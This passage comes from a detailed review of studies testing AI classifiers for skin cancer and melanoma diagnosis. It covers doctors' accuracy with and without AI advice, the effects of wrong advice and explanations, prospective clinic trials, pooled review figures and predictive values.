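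Trainees' accuracy rose from 46.5% to 58.3% with ModelDerm, and from 46.1% to 51.8% in a control group that only took a second look, according to Kim's doctoral thesis, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (2022). The second look may therefore account for about half of the apparent benefit, although the control group's rise was small enough to be due to chance.

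A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing different patients. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports one from a hospital in Seoul. A journal commentary, *Toward Augmented Intelligence* (2022), calls it the first in dermatology to test clinicians working with AI. Four interns and four first-year dermatology residents examined 576 patients with suspicious lesions. For each patient, a random draw decided whether the doctors could upload photographs to a newer version of ModelDerm and see its five most likely diagnoses and a malignancy score. Biopsies supplied the correct diagnosis in 524 cases, and senior dermatologists made the diagnosis in the other 52.

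The trainees named the correct disease in 53.9% of cases with AI and 43.8% without. Nearly all of the benefit went to the interns, who got 54.7% right with AI and 30.7% without. Based on the published totals, the residents scored about 53% with AI and 56% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The classifier thus brought the interns up to roughly the level of first-year residents. This is better evidence than a reader study provides, because the doctors could question and examine the patient and 30 of the conditions were missing from ModelDerm's training data. But it comes from eight doctors at one hospital, who knew when they had AI help.

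AI tools can also help people with no medical training identify skin conditions. *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (Practical Dermatology, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which 2,345 American adults tried to name skin conditions from photographs. Those who searched the web were right 7.9% of the time, those who used an AI tool 22.8%, and those who saw suggestions from a panel of dermatologists 36.2% (Lutton, 2026). The AI tool did little to help participants decide what to do next, which matters more to a patient than the name of the disease.

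Better classifiers might increase all these gains. In the 2026 comparison with 652 physicians, the first-generation CNN was less accurate than the average physician, so its advice would have helped little, whereas PanDerm was more accurate. Tschandl's results therefore apply to cases that suit the classifier.

### Sorting home photographs and reconsidering removals

Tschandl's group also tested the CNN as a filter for photographs that patients take themselves. They reused images from a trial in Queensland in which people at high risk of skin cancer checked their own skin with a mobile dermoscope. Ninety-three participants sent in 1,521 photographs of 596 lesions that worried them. The CNN named the correct disease in 53.9% of the photographs, compared with 76.2% of the curated images.

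For the filter, the team ignored the disease names and used a malignancy threshold of 0.17, taken from the cutoff that raters had chosen in the first experiment. The filter flagged a lesion if any photograph of it scored above the threshold, and flagged a patient if any of their lesions was flagged.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single photographs | 58.7% | 93.3% |
| Lesions | 81.1% | 88.3% |
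| Patients | 95.2% | 59.2% |

Sensitivity rises and specificity falls down the table because each further photograph gives the CNN another chance to flag something. The high sensitivity for patients must represent 20 of 21 people, since the sample held only 37 malignant lesions, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 77% to 99%. A patient with cancer counted as recognised even if the CNN flagged only a harmless mole. The sensitivity for lesions is more informative, and it means that the CNN missed seven of the 37.

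None of the 37 was a melanoma, and 29 were actinic keratoses or very early carcinomas, so the experiment provides no evidence that a classifier can safely sort home photographs for melanoma. It does suggest that asking patients for several pictures of each lesion is worthwhile.

In another experiment, eight dermatologists and three residents reconsidered lesions that they had examined in person and that surgeons had later removed. The team showed them the images again with the patient's details and the CNN's probabilities, without telling them that these were their own patients. In 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions (15.5%), the doctors now chose monitoring over removal, and they did not make more wrong changes on malignant lesions. The share of their diagnoses that were correct rose from 55.6% to 75.0%.

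Sparing one patient in six an unnecessary operation would be a benefit, but with so few decisions, the true share could be from about 8% to 29%. No comparison group reconsidered its decisions without the CNN, so a second look may again explain part of the change. Monitoring is also safe only if the patient returns for follow-up.

### When the advice is wrong

Tschandl's group then tested what happens when a classifier fails. They recruited 155 raters and gave them only the most helpful kind of support, the probabilities for all seven diagnoses. Each batch included seven contest images with the CNN's real output, eight of the home photographs, and two contest images with altered output. If the CNN had favoured the correct diagnosis for an image chosen for alteration, the team rearranged its probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked highest.

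The 155 raters had a median gain in accuracy of 9.5% with the real output and a median loss of 6.3% with the altered output. Every experience group was vulnerable to the altered output, including the 14 raters with more than ten years' experience. All the raters had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the CNN's output, but this did not protect them.

The size of the loss is uncertain because it was measured on two images per batch. It might overstate the danger, since the team altered only images that the CNN had classified correctly. Those were probably easier, so raters had more correct answers to lose. It might also understate the danger, because a random wrong diagnosis is often implausible and a doctor can dismiss it. A real classifier is more likely to mistake a melanoma for a nevus, an error that doctors also make.

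Han and colleagues observed real errors that ModelDerm made on actual patients, whom the trainees had questioned and examined. When its first three suggestions were all wrong, the trainees' accuracy dropped by 12.2%.

The gain and the loss have the same cause. In the following invented example, a doctor alone gets 64 of 100 diagnoses right. On familiar images the classifier gets 80 right. In 24 cases only the classifier is right, and in eight only the doctor is. On images from an unfamiliar camera the classifier gets 40 right. It is then the only one to be right in 12 cases, and the doctor in 36. The doctor's final score depends on how often the doctor switches to the classifier's diagnosis:

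correct diagnoses = doctor alone + switching rate × (only classifier right − only doctor right)

| Doctor switches to the classifier's diagnosis | Correct on familiar images | Correct on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 64 | 64 |
| In half of disagreements | 72 | 52 |
| In all disagreements | 80 | 40 |
| In three-quarters when only the classifier is right, one-quarter when only the doctor is | 80 | 64 |

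A doctor who trusts the classifier equally in every case can improve results in one column only by worsening them in the other. The last doctor avoids this by changing their diagnosis more readily when the classifier is right than when it is wrong, even without knowing which images are unfamiliar. Results therefore depend on how well doctors judge which advice to follow, and their average level of trust is a poor measure of that.

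When the CNN's top diagnosis contradicted theirs, experts in Tschandl's study switched in 29.8% of cases where they had been confident and 53.9% where they had not. The least experienced raters tended to switch even when confident, so the group with the most to gain from good advice is also poorly protected when the advice is wrong.

Raters of all kinds switched to the CNN's diagnosis more often when the CNN gave it a much higher probability than the rater's. That is reasonable only if the probabilities are reliable, and they often are not on images from other clinics.

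Most doctors would still benefit on average if wrong advice were rare and scattered, but a classifier's errors tend to cluster. A clinic whose camera prints a scale bar that misleads the classifier on each picture could get bad advice about most of its harmless moles, while the same product works well elsewhere.

### Skin tone and the order of the buttons

Wrong advice did much less harm in a larger experiment, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 389 board-certified dermatologists, 459 primary care physicians and other doctors, from 39 countries. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, then saw one suggestion from a classifier, which they could make their leading diagnosis, add to their list or ignore. The photographs showed mostly inflammatory diseases,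 such as eczema, and one cancer, a skin lymphoma that resembles them. None of the eight main diseases was melanoma.

The classifier was right 47% of the time. With its help, the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses for the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36%, and that of primary care physicians rose from 13% to 22%. When the classifier's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points in both groups, a drop that could be due to chance.

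Most of the doctors' first answers were already wrong, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. They could also add a doubtful suggestion to their list without giving up their own diagnosis, which Tschandl's raters could not do. After each image they learned the correct diagnosis, so they could see that the classifier was often mistaken.

Groh's team had designed the classifier to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. Without its help, primary care physicians' leading diagnoses were three percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light, and its suggestions widened that gap by five points. The team found no significant widening among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about what a disease looks like on dark skin, and so cannot tell which suggestions to rule out. A classifier that is equally accurate on light and dark skin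 when tested alone can therefore still lead to unequal care, and only a test with its intended users would show this.

Screen layout mattered as much as many of the differences between classifiers. Groh's team showed half the doctors the same three buttons in reverse order, with the option to replace the leading diagnosis at the bottom. These doctors chose that option nine percentage points less often. As a result, leading diagnoses were less accurate than with the original order, by 12 points among dermatologists and seven points among primary care physicians. The reversed layout would presumably protect doctors from a classifier that was usually wrong.

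### Whether explanations help

If doctors could see what a classifier's diagnosis was based on, they might recognise when that basis was poor. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explaining skin cancer classifiers, 17 of which used image-based explanations. Heat maps are a common example, but a doctor who finds something suspicious in the highlighted area may wrongly assume that the classifier relied on it.

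In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent that mistake. Fourteen dermatologists marked the features, such as thick branched lines or grey patterns, that justified the diagnosis in 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi. The team trained a CNN to detect these features and to diagnose melanoma if it found at least two that are typical of the disease. The CNN could name each feature it found and outline it on the image. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, about the same as that of a standard CNN.

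In one study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the CNN's diagnoses, and finally with the diagnoses and explanations.

| | Alone | With diagnoses | With diagnoses and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the CNN | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the CNN was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The CNN's diagnoses improved the clinicians' accuracy, and adding explanations made almost no further difference to it. But the explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the CNN by 17.5% and their confidence in their own answers by 12.3%. With explanations, the clinicians also agreed with the CNN's mistakes about five percentage points more often, though this may be chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). When the CNN was wrong, the clinicians were also wrong in about two-thirds of cases. They would presumably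 have misjudged some of those lesions without its advice.

In the final round, the team also showed the clinicians the CNN's calibrated certainty for each diagnosis. This did not make them more sceptical of uncertain diagnoses. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated their trust at 6.95 when the CNN's certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low.

A later experiment was more favourable to explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used a better CNN that presented only its most confident explanation. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the classifier's diagnoses alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The 2.8-point gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists had also already seen the images when they received the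 explanations, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

The team tracked the dermatologists' eyes. When the dermatologists saw the CNN's diagnosis without an explanation, their gaze paused an average of 14.2 times if they agreed with it and 19.6 times if they disagreed. Explanations did not remove this difference. Difficult lesions may both cause disagreement and take longer to examine. Still, the pattern suggests that doctors examine a lesion less closely when the classifier agrees with them, so a mistake they share with it could easily go unnoticed. When the CNN was wrong, explanations did not significantly change how much the dermatologists looked at the image.

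Neither experiment shows that explanations reduce the harm from wrong advice. The first suggests that explanations might increase the harm, because they raised trust in both correct and wrong advice.

### Training and the risk of losing skill

Doctors might instead learn from experience when to trust a classifier. Groh's team found some evidence of this by giving some of their doctors a simulated classifier that was right 84% of the time instead of the ordinary one, without telling anyone how accurate either version was. On the 236 images where both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their list in 47% of cases with the better version and 40% with the ordinary one. Primary care physicians did so in 61% and 54% of cases. The doctors evidently noticed the difference in quality from the correct answers they saw after each image.

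Few clinics could offer such quick feedback. A doctor may wait days for a biopsy result, and never gets one for a mole left on the skin. A hospital could train its staff on stored images with known diagnoses, including some that its classifier gets wrong. That would teach them how the classifier fails on the hospital's own patients and cameras. But learning which suggestions to reject is harder than learning how often to trust the classifier, which is what the doctors in Groh's experiment learned.

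A randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm was designed to find out which human factors make clinicians depend on AI when they assess dermoscopic images sent from elsewhere, according to MedPath's *AI-Augmented Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Teledermatoscopy*. It began in February 2023 with a target of only 30 participants. Syfrah, which tracks registered trials, lists it as past its expected completion date, with its status unknown.

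Regular use might also weaken doctors' ability to diagnose without the classifier, which would matter when it was unavailable or wrong. The experiments by Tschandl, Groh and Chanda were too short to show this, and Han's trial compared assisted and unassisted diagnoses made over the same months. Testing for it would require giving a classifier to one group of trainees for a year or more, withholding it from a similar group, and then having both groups diagnose without it. The eye-tracking results give some reason for concern, because trainees who look less closely when the classifier agrees with them get less practice at examining lesions.

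People can also learn diagnostic clues from a classifier. Tschandl's group noticed that their CNN focused unusually heavily on the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, and realised that sun damage there was a useful clue. They gave 189 fourth-year medical students a half-hour introduction to dermoscopy and had them diagnose 25 images. A lecturer then told the students about the clue, and they repeated the test.

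After the students heard the clue, their correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and their correct diagnoses overall rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. The improvement on the six actinic keratoses among the 25 images accounts for nearly all of the overall gain, so the students did not simply improve through practice. But they took the second test immediately after hearing the clue, on the same images, and the team did not check whether they still remembered it later.

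## Prospective studies in clinics

Most of the experiments described so far used stored images. In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients as they come to the clinic and record each diagnosis before anyone knows the biopsy result. The pictures come from the clinic's own cameras, and doctors can examine and question the patient as usual. But like Esteva's tests, most prospective studies are limited to lesions that a doctor already finds suspicious.

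### Why most studies include only suspicious lesions

Of the 11 prospective studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed, nine enrolled only patients whose lesions were pigmented, melanocytic or suspected of being melanoma. This is largely because melanoma is rare among ordinary moles and researchers cannot remove them all for biopsy. For example, in one part of a 2023 trial in Australia and Austria, described in *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence*, Menzies, Sinz and colleagues examined 5,696 pigmented lesions on 66 high-risk patients, and only 18 were malignant.

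Preselection tends to raise measured sensitivity and lower measured specificity, as does testing only on removed lesions. Its effect on a classifier's sensitivity is less certain than its effect on the doctors', because the classifier might have caught some of the melanomas that no doctor suspected and that therefore never entered the study.

Leaving out the easy lesions can lower an algorithm's AUC substantially. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) reports the PROVE-AI study, which tested the algorithm that had won the 2020 ISIC contest. Its AUC was 0.949 on all the contest's test images, 0.854 on only those with a biopsy diagnosis, and 0.857 on suspicious lesions in the clinic. The algorithm therefore did as well on new patients as on stored images of similar difficulty. Comparing only 0.949 with 0.857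 would wrongly suggest that its performance had not carried over to the clinic.

### What the pooled figures leave out

Laiouar-Pedari's team assessed the 11 studies with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Reviewers rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear in four areas: how the researchers selected patients, how they ran the test, how they established the correct diagnosis, and whether the timing of the tests or the loss of patients could have distorted the result. In the first three, they also rate how well the study matches the clinical situation of interest.

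The nine studies with preselected patients scored poorly on patient selection. Nine studies also scored lower because they classified lesions only as melanoma or not, whereas a dermatologist has to tell melanoma from many other conditions. In nine, the risk of bias from the reference standard was unclear because the papers did not report whether the pathologists knew the dermatologist's diagnosis. These ratings identify possible bias but do not measure its size.

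In the pooled results, dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.3%, and AI had 80.9% and 75.6%. The team concluded that AI performs comparably to dermatologists. However, the AI figures are simple averages of ten results, whose sensitivities ranged from 16.4% to 100% and specificities from 37.4% to 98.3%. A clinic using one classifier could therefore get much better or worse results than the average.

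The average also depends heavily on one product. Four of the ten results come from DERM, a classifier used in English hospitals, because Thomas and colleagues reported results separately for two versions at two clinics. Without those four results, the average AI sensitivity falls to 69.5% and the average specificity rises to 78.8%. Each result counted equally, whether it was based on 18 melanomas or 140.

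Diao and colleagues, who excluded DERM, found a sensitivity of 75.7% and a specificity of 85.9% for AI, against 77.3% and 79.3% for dermoscopy. When they kept only one AI result and one main group of readers per study, the figures were 85.5% and 73.1% for AI and 87.9% and 77.9% for dermoscopy, so AI's specificity was now lower than dermoscopy's instead of higher. These shifts are larger than most of the differences the two reviews were meant to detect.

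The pooled averages also come from partly different patients. The dermatologists' average is based on nine studies and the AI average on five, and only three studies contributed to both. Those three are the most informative because doctors and classifiers judged the same lesions.

### Three studies with doctors and classifiers on the same lesions

| Study and reader | Sensitivity for melanoma | Specificity |
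|---|---|---|
| **MacLellan, 59 melanomas, 150 benign lesions** | | |
| Dermatologists in the clinic | 96.6% | 29.3% |
| Moleanalyzer Pro | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Older FotoFinder algorithm | 83.1% | 75.3% |
| **Menzies, 55 melanomas, 117 other lesions** | | |
| Specialists | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Trainees | 41.8% | 72.6% |
| New seven-diagnosis algorithm | 50.9% | 94.0% |
| ISIC algorithm | 16.4% | 98.3% |
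| **Winkler, 38 melanomas, 190 nevi** | | |
| Dermatologists | 84.2% | 72.1% |
| Moleanalyzer Pro | 81.6% | 88.9% |

Every classifier in the three studies caught fewer melanomas than the dermatologists or specialists and raised fewer false alarms. In the pooled figures from Laiouar-Pedari's team, however, AI had slightly higher sensitivity than dermatologists and almost the same specificity. The team suggest that dermatologists raised more false alarms in the three studies because they tend to recommend a biopsy when in doubt.

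*The use of noninvasive imaging techniques in the diagnosis of melanoma* (MacLellan, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in Halifax, Nova Scotia. Dermatologists referred patients whose lesions they found hard to diagnose. One of two experienced dermatologists examined each lesion and recommended removing it, leaving it or watching it. Surgeons then removed all 209 lesions regardless of the advice, so every lesion had a biopsy result. The researchers had no funding from the manufacturers.

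A recommendation to remove a lesion counted as a diagnosis of melanoma. By that measure, the dermatologists missed two melanomas and recommended removing 106 benign lesions. Moleanalyzer Pro, the commercial classifier used in Haenssle's and Winkler's earlier studies, missed seven melanomas and flagged about 32 benign lesions. Following the classifier instead of the dermatologists would have spared about 74 patients an unnecessary operation but missed five more melanomas. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed melanoma is than an unnecessary operation, and most dermatologists would probably not consider it one.

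Moleanalyzer Pro flagged both melanomas that the dermatologists missed, so removing every lesion that either the classifier or the dermatologists flagged would have caught all 59 melanomas, but it would also have removed at least 106 benign lesions. The classifier's specificity may not apply to ordinary practice, because MacLellan's team excluded lesions on the palms and soles, ulcerated lesions, and patients with skin darker than Fitzpatrick type III, and classifiers often perform poorly in these cases.

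Menzies and colleagues ran their trial at two specialist centres, where specialists, trainees and two algorithms assessed 172 pigmented lesions that doctors had already decided to biopsy or remove. The algorithms ran on a mobile phone with a simple optical attachment. One was new and chose among seven diagnoses. The other had won the 2018 ISIC contest, according to a commentary on the trial, *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence* (Matin and Dinnes, 2023). It had outperformed experts in the large online reader study that grew out of that contest.

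In the clinic, the contest winner recognised only nine of the 55 melanomas, compared with 34 for the specialists, 28 for the new algorithm and 23 for the trainees. It got 105 of 172 diagnoses right overall, more than the trainees (90) but fewer than the specialists (125) and the new algorithm (127). Menzies and colleagues concluded that researchers should be cautious about extrapolating from experimental studies to clinical practice.

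The contest winner labelled only 11 of the 172 lesions "melanoma", so its failure was probably due partly to too high a threshold for that diagnosis. Two-thirds of the contest's training images showed nevi, and a network that reports only its most likely diagnosis will tend to favour a common one. A lower threshold would have caught more melanomas but also raised more false alarms. Another possible explanation is that the phone camera differed from the dermoscopic cameras used for the training images. Laiouar-Pedari's team point instead to the size and variety of the training data, noting that algorithms trained on larger and more diverse collections did better. The trial cannot show how much each factor contributed.

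The difference between the specialists and the new algorithm is much less certain, because it amounts to six melanomas and could be due to chance. A melanoma that the algorithm called a basal cell carcinoma also counted as a miss, although the patient would still have been treated. Matin and Dinnes point out that the diagnostic part of the trial did not examine how such errors would affect care.

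In the trial's other part, which covered the 5,696 lesions, doctors and algorithms chose between dismissing a lesion, taking a biopsy and checking again after three months. When Menzies and colleagues treated monitoring as equivalent to dismissal, the best version of the new algorithm made the correct decision 0.5 percentage points less often than specialists, which amounts to about 28 more wrong decisions across 66 patients. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well cancers are detected in such a sample, because a program that dismissed every lesion would have been right 99.7% of the time. In MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI*, Kittler, one of the researchers, said the AI tended to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would.

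Diao and colleagues attribute the differences between AI systems almost entirely to their thresholds, because sensitivity and the false-alarm rate rose together across the six AI results they pooled, with a correlation of 1.00. Thresholds clearly matter a great deal, but this conclusion is too strong. Six results are too few to establish a perfect correlation, and in MacLellan's study, Moleanalyzer Pro beat the older FotoFinder algorithm on both sensitivity and specificity for the same lesions, which a difference in threshold cannot explain.

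### A threshold fixed in advance

The PROVE-AI study tested All Data Are Ext (ADAE), a freely available algorithm that combines the scores of 18 neural networks. Before the study began, Marchetti's team set the algorithm's threshold at the score where it had caught 95% of the melanomas in the contest's test images. They applied the algorithm to 603 lesions that dermatologists in New York and New Jersey had decided to biopsy, 95 of which were melanomas.

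ADAE flagged 92 of the 95 melanomas, a sensitivity of 96.8% (95% confidence interval 91.1% to 98.9%). A threshold chosen on stored images therefore worked as intended on new patients. This was a fairly easy test, because Memorial Sloan Kettering, which ran the study, was also one of the six centres that had supplied the contest's test images.

However, ADAE's specificity was only 37.4%, as it cleared 190 of the 508 lesions that were not melanoma. A clinic that biopsied only the flagged lesions would have avoided nearly a third of its biopsies and missed three melanomas. ADAE also flagged every basal and squamous cell carcinoma.

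ADAE's specificity varied widely with the doctor who chose the lesions. One dermatologist supplied 389 of the 603 lesions and biopsied about 17 for each melanoma. ADAE cleared 45% of that doctor's harmless lesions. Another biopsied about two lesions per melanoma, and ADAE flagged all 27 of that doctor's harmless lesions. The overall specificity of 37.4% therefore mostly reflects the first doctor's lesions. A dermatologist who already biopsies only highly suspicious lesions would gain little from ADAE at this threshold.

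ADAE also did worse in older patients, correctly ruling out melanoma for 24% of the non-melanomas in patients 65 and over, compared with 46% in younger patients. Marchetti's team suggest it would help most with suspicious moles on the trunk or limbs of younger people.

The dermatologists estimated the chance of melanoma for each lesion before seeing ADAE's score. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.857 for ADAE. This comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, who had already used their judgement to choose lesions that looked suspicious. Among these lesions, their estimates were only slightly better than diameter alone, which had an AUC of 0.758.

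After seeing the score, the dermatologists estimated the chance of melanoma again and said what they would do if they could change their plan. Their AUC rose to 0.816. They would have skipped 175 biopsies, 171 of lesions that were not melanoma and four of invasive melanomas. ADAE had flagged three of those four. The dermatologists would still have biopsied two of the three melanomas that ADAE missed.

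No patient was harmed, because all the lesions were biopsied as planned. But since the dermatologists had already chosen to biopsy every lesion, the study could only show them deciding against biopsies, and could not test whether the score would help them catch melanomas they had overlooked. The study also had no group of doctors who reconsidered without a score, so a second look may explain part of the improvement.

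### Eight German hospitals

*Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test of ADAE on 1,910 suspicious lesions from 1,716 patients at eight German university hospitals, with four different camera set-ups. Doctors took six dermoscopic pictures of each lesion from different angles, and the researchers averaged ADAE's scores, which should reduce the inconsistency that single pictures cause. The doctors avoided ink marks, so the images were probably cleaner than those in routine care.

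The team used one hospital's lesions to set the threshold, aiming for a sensitivity of at least 85%, and tested ADAE on lesions from the other seven hospitals. Its sensitivity there was 92.2%. The diagnoses dermatologists recorded when they examined the patients had a sensitivity of 73.4%. The study counted doctors still in training as dermatologists.

Heinlein's group also counted the lesions that ADAE or the dermatologist, or both, had classified correctly. They argue from these counts that combining the two could beat either alone. The same counts make it possible to calculate what two simple rules would achieve:

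| Rule for calling a lesion melanoma | Melanomas flagged (of 653) | Other lesions cleared (of 918) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist suspects it | 479 | 760 | 73.4% | 82.8% | 78.1% |
| ADAE flags it | 602 | 618 | 92.2% | 67.3% | 79.8% |
| Either one | 623 | 545 | 95.4% | 59.4% | 77.4% |
| Both | 458 | 833 | 70.1% | 90.7% | 80.4% |

ADAE found 123 more melanomas than the dermatologists and raised 142 more false alarms. Neither rule for combining ADAE's diagnoses with the dermatologists' does much better than ADAE alone. Each mainly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, as changing a classifier's threshold would. A doctor who knew when to trust ADAE could do better than both rules, but this study did not test that.

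The difference in balanced accuracy between ADAE and the dermatologists is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. The published p-value for ADAE's advantage, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵, mainly reflects how many resamplings the team ran, because they calculated it by comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same lesions. It is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, but the differences in sensitivity and specificity are large enough to be convincing without it.

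ADAE found no additional cancers despite its higher sensitivity, because doctors had already decided to remove every lesion in the study, including the melanomas that dermatologists misdiagnosed. The 73.4% is the share of melanomas that the dermatologists diagnosed as melanoma. The result would matter more for a doctor who relied on the diagnosis to decide whether to operate, but the study did not examine ADAE's effect on such decisions.

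The results suggest that ADAE might help when dermatologists are less sure of a diagnosis. The dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. On the 425 lesions where they were most confident, their balanced accuracy was 89.9% and ADAE's was 82.0%. On the 424 lesions they rated 3, their balanced accuracy was 66.2% and ADAE's was 76.7%. This fits Tschandl's finding that advice helps experts mainly when they hesitate.

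According to the published version, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, ADAE's advantage was also concentrated in certain types of melanoma. ADAE recognised 41 of 45 lentigo maligna melanomas, which grow on sun-damaged skin, while the dermatologists recognised 27. Of 57 nodular melanomas, which tend to be thick and dangerous, the dermatologists recognised 56 and ADAE recognised 55. On the palms and soles, ADAE had a lower balanced accuracy than the dermatologists (64.9% against 79.8%), but there were only 29 such lesions.

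ADAE's AUC was 0.921 at six of the hospitals combined but 0.775 at the seventh. Patients at that hospital were slightly older and had lighter skin, but Heinlein's group could not establish the cause of the difference. The lower figure is imprecise because the hospital contributed only 66 lesions. Still, a clinic considering ADAE could not know in advance whether its own results would be more like those of the six hospitals or the seventh.

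### Dermatologists deciding with a classifier

Only one study in the two reviews measured dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity on their own patients before and after they saw a classifier's score. In *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (2023), Winkler's group had 22 dermatologists at two centres examine 188 patients. For each suspicious mole, the dermatologists estimated the probability of malignancy from 0 to 1 and chose whether to remove the mole, follow it up or do nothing. They then saw Moleanalyzer Pro's score and could change both answers.

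| | Dermatologists alone | With Moleanalyzer Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (38 melanomas) | 84.2% | 100% |
| Specificity (190 nevi) | 72.1% | 83.7% |
| Nevi they would remove | 104 | 84 |

In their summary, Laiouar-Pedari's team give the sensitivity with AI assistance as 91.9%, but that is the balanced accuracy. Their detailed results and Winkler's paper both give a sensitivity of 100%.

The dermatologists alone missed six melanomas and Moleanalyzer Pro alone missed seven, but together they missed none. The doctors evidently followed the classifier on the melanomas they had missed and kept their own diagnosis on the ones it had missed. Doctors in Tschandl's experiment with altered output often did not trust the classifier so selectively. However, Moleanalyzer Pro's output had not been altered, and the sample included only 38 melanomas, so the 95% confidence interval for the assisted sensitivity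 extends down to 90.8%.

The reference standard may also have favoured the assisted diagnoses. Only 125 of the 228 lesions had a biopsy result, and the researchers classified the rest by follow-up and expert consensus. If a dermatologist left a melanoma in place after a reassuring score from the classifier, the researchers could have recorded it as a nevus, a form of verification bias. No dermatologists reconsidered their diagnoses without the classifier, although a second look alone accounted for about half of the apparent gain in the Korean study by Kim and colleagues. Winkler's group has ties to the product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

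The drop in planned removals, from 104 nevi to 84, is closer to what patients would notice than a change in diagnostic accuracy. Before seeing the classifier's score, the dermatologists rated only 53 of the 190 nevi as probably malignant but planned to remove 104. A study that counts only diagnoses would therefore underestimate how many people have unnecessary surgery.

Dermatologists with less dermoscopy experience gained the most, and those with five years' experience or less assessed about three-quarters of the lesions, so the average gain would probably be smaller in a clinic staffed by experts.

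### Trials that measure what happens to patients

Prospective evidence has grown slowly. Laiouar-Pedari's team searched for studies up to July 2025 and Diao's team up to the end of January 2026, but none of the studies Diao's team included appeared after 2024. The large 2026 comparison with 652 physicians used stored cases.

Nearly all of these patients were at specialist clinics. Classifiers might be more useful to general practitioners, who miss more melanomas and see far more harmless moles. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a prospective trial of an AI decision-support app at 36 primary care centres in Sweden, but the two reviews covered dermatologists and left such studies out of their main results.

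None of the studies in this section shows that patients live longer, or have thinner melanomas at diagnosis, when their doctors use a classifier. Even the randomised trial in Seoul measured only whether trainees named the right disease. The skin app trial described earlier came closer to measuring benefit to patients because it counted diagnoses and doctor's visits.

Nobody has done more because, by a rough calculation, the trial would have to be very large. If dermatologists missed 10% of melanomas without a classifier and 5% with one, a randomised trial would need about 430 melanomas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main dermatologists in PROVE-AI, all skin cancer specialists, diagnosed between 1.5 and 1.8 melanomas per 100 clinic visits. At that rate, the trial would need roughly 50,000 visits, followed by years of checks to find missed melanomas. A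 trial measuring deaths would have to be far larger.

Marchetti and colleagues call for randomised trials of ADAE in clinical use. Unnecessary removals are much more common than missed melanomas, so a trial with a few hundred patients could measure whether a classifier reduces unnecessary removals. But fewer removals would be a benefit only if doctors did not also leave more melanomas in place, and a trial that small could not rule that out.

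## Decision thresholds, rare melanomas and products now in use

In the prospective studies of suspicious lesions, melanomas made up between about a sixth and two-fifths of the sample. They are much rarer where companies now sell classifiers. About one in 40 of the lesions that one product assessed in English hospitals was a melanoma, and the share must be smaller still among the moles that people photograph at home. The chance that a flagged lesion is a melanoma, or that a cleared one is not, depends on this share, called the prevalence, as well as on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

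### What a flag or an all-clear means

The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged lesion is melanoma. The negative predictive value is the chance that a cleared lesion is not melanoma. Both follow from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Out of all lesions, the share that are melanomas and get flagged is sensitivity × prevalence. The share that are something else and get flagged anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). The positive predictive value is the melanomas' part of that total:

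positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same reasoning for the cleared lesions gives:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

In the PROVE-AI study, Marchetti and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4% for the algorithm ADAE. The table applies these figures to the study's lesions and to a hypothetical 10,000 lesions, 1% of them melanomas.

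| | PROVE-AI (603 lesions) | Melanoma in 1 of 100 (10,000 lesions) |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 92 of 95 | 97 of 100 |
| Other lesions flagged | 318 of 508 | 6,197 of 9,900 |
| Positive predictive value | 22.4% | 1.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.4% | 99.9% |

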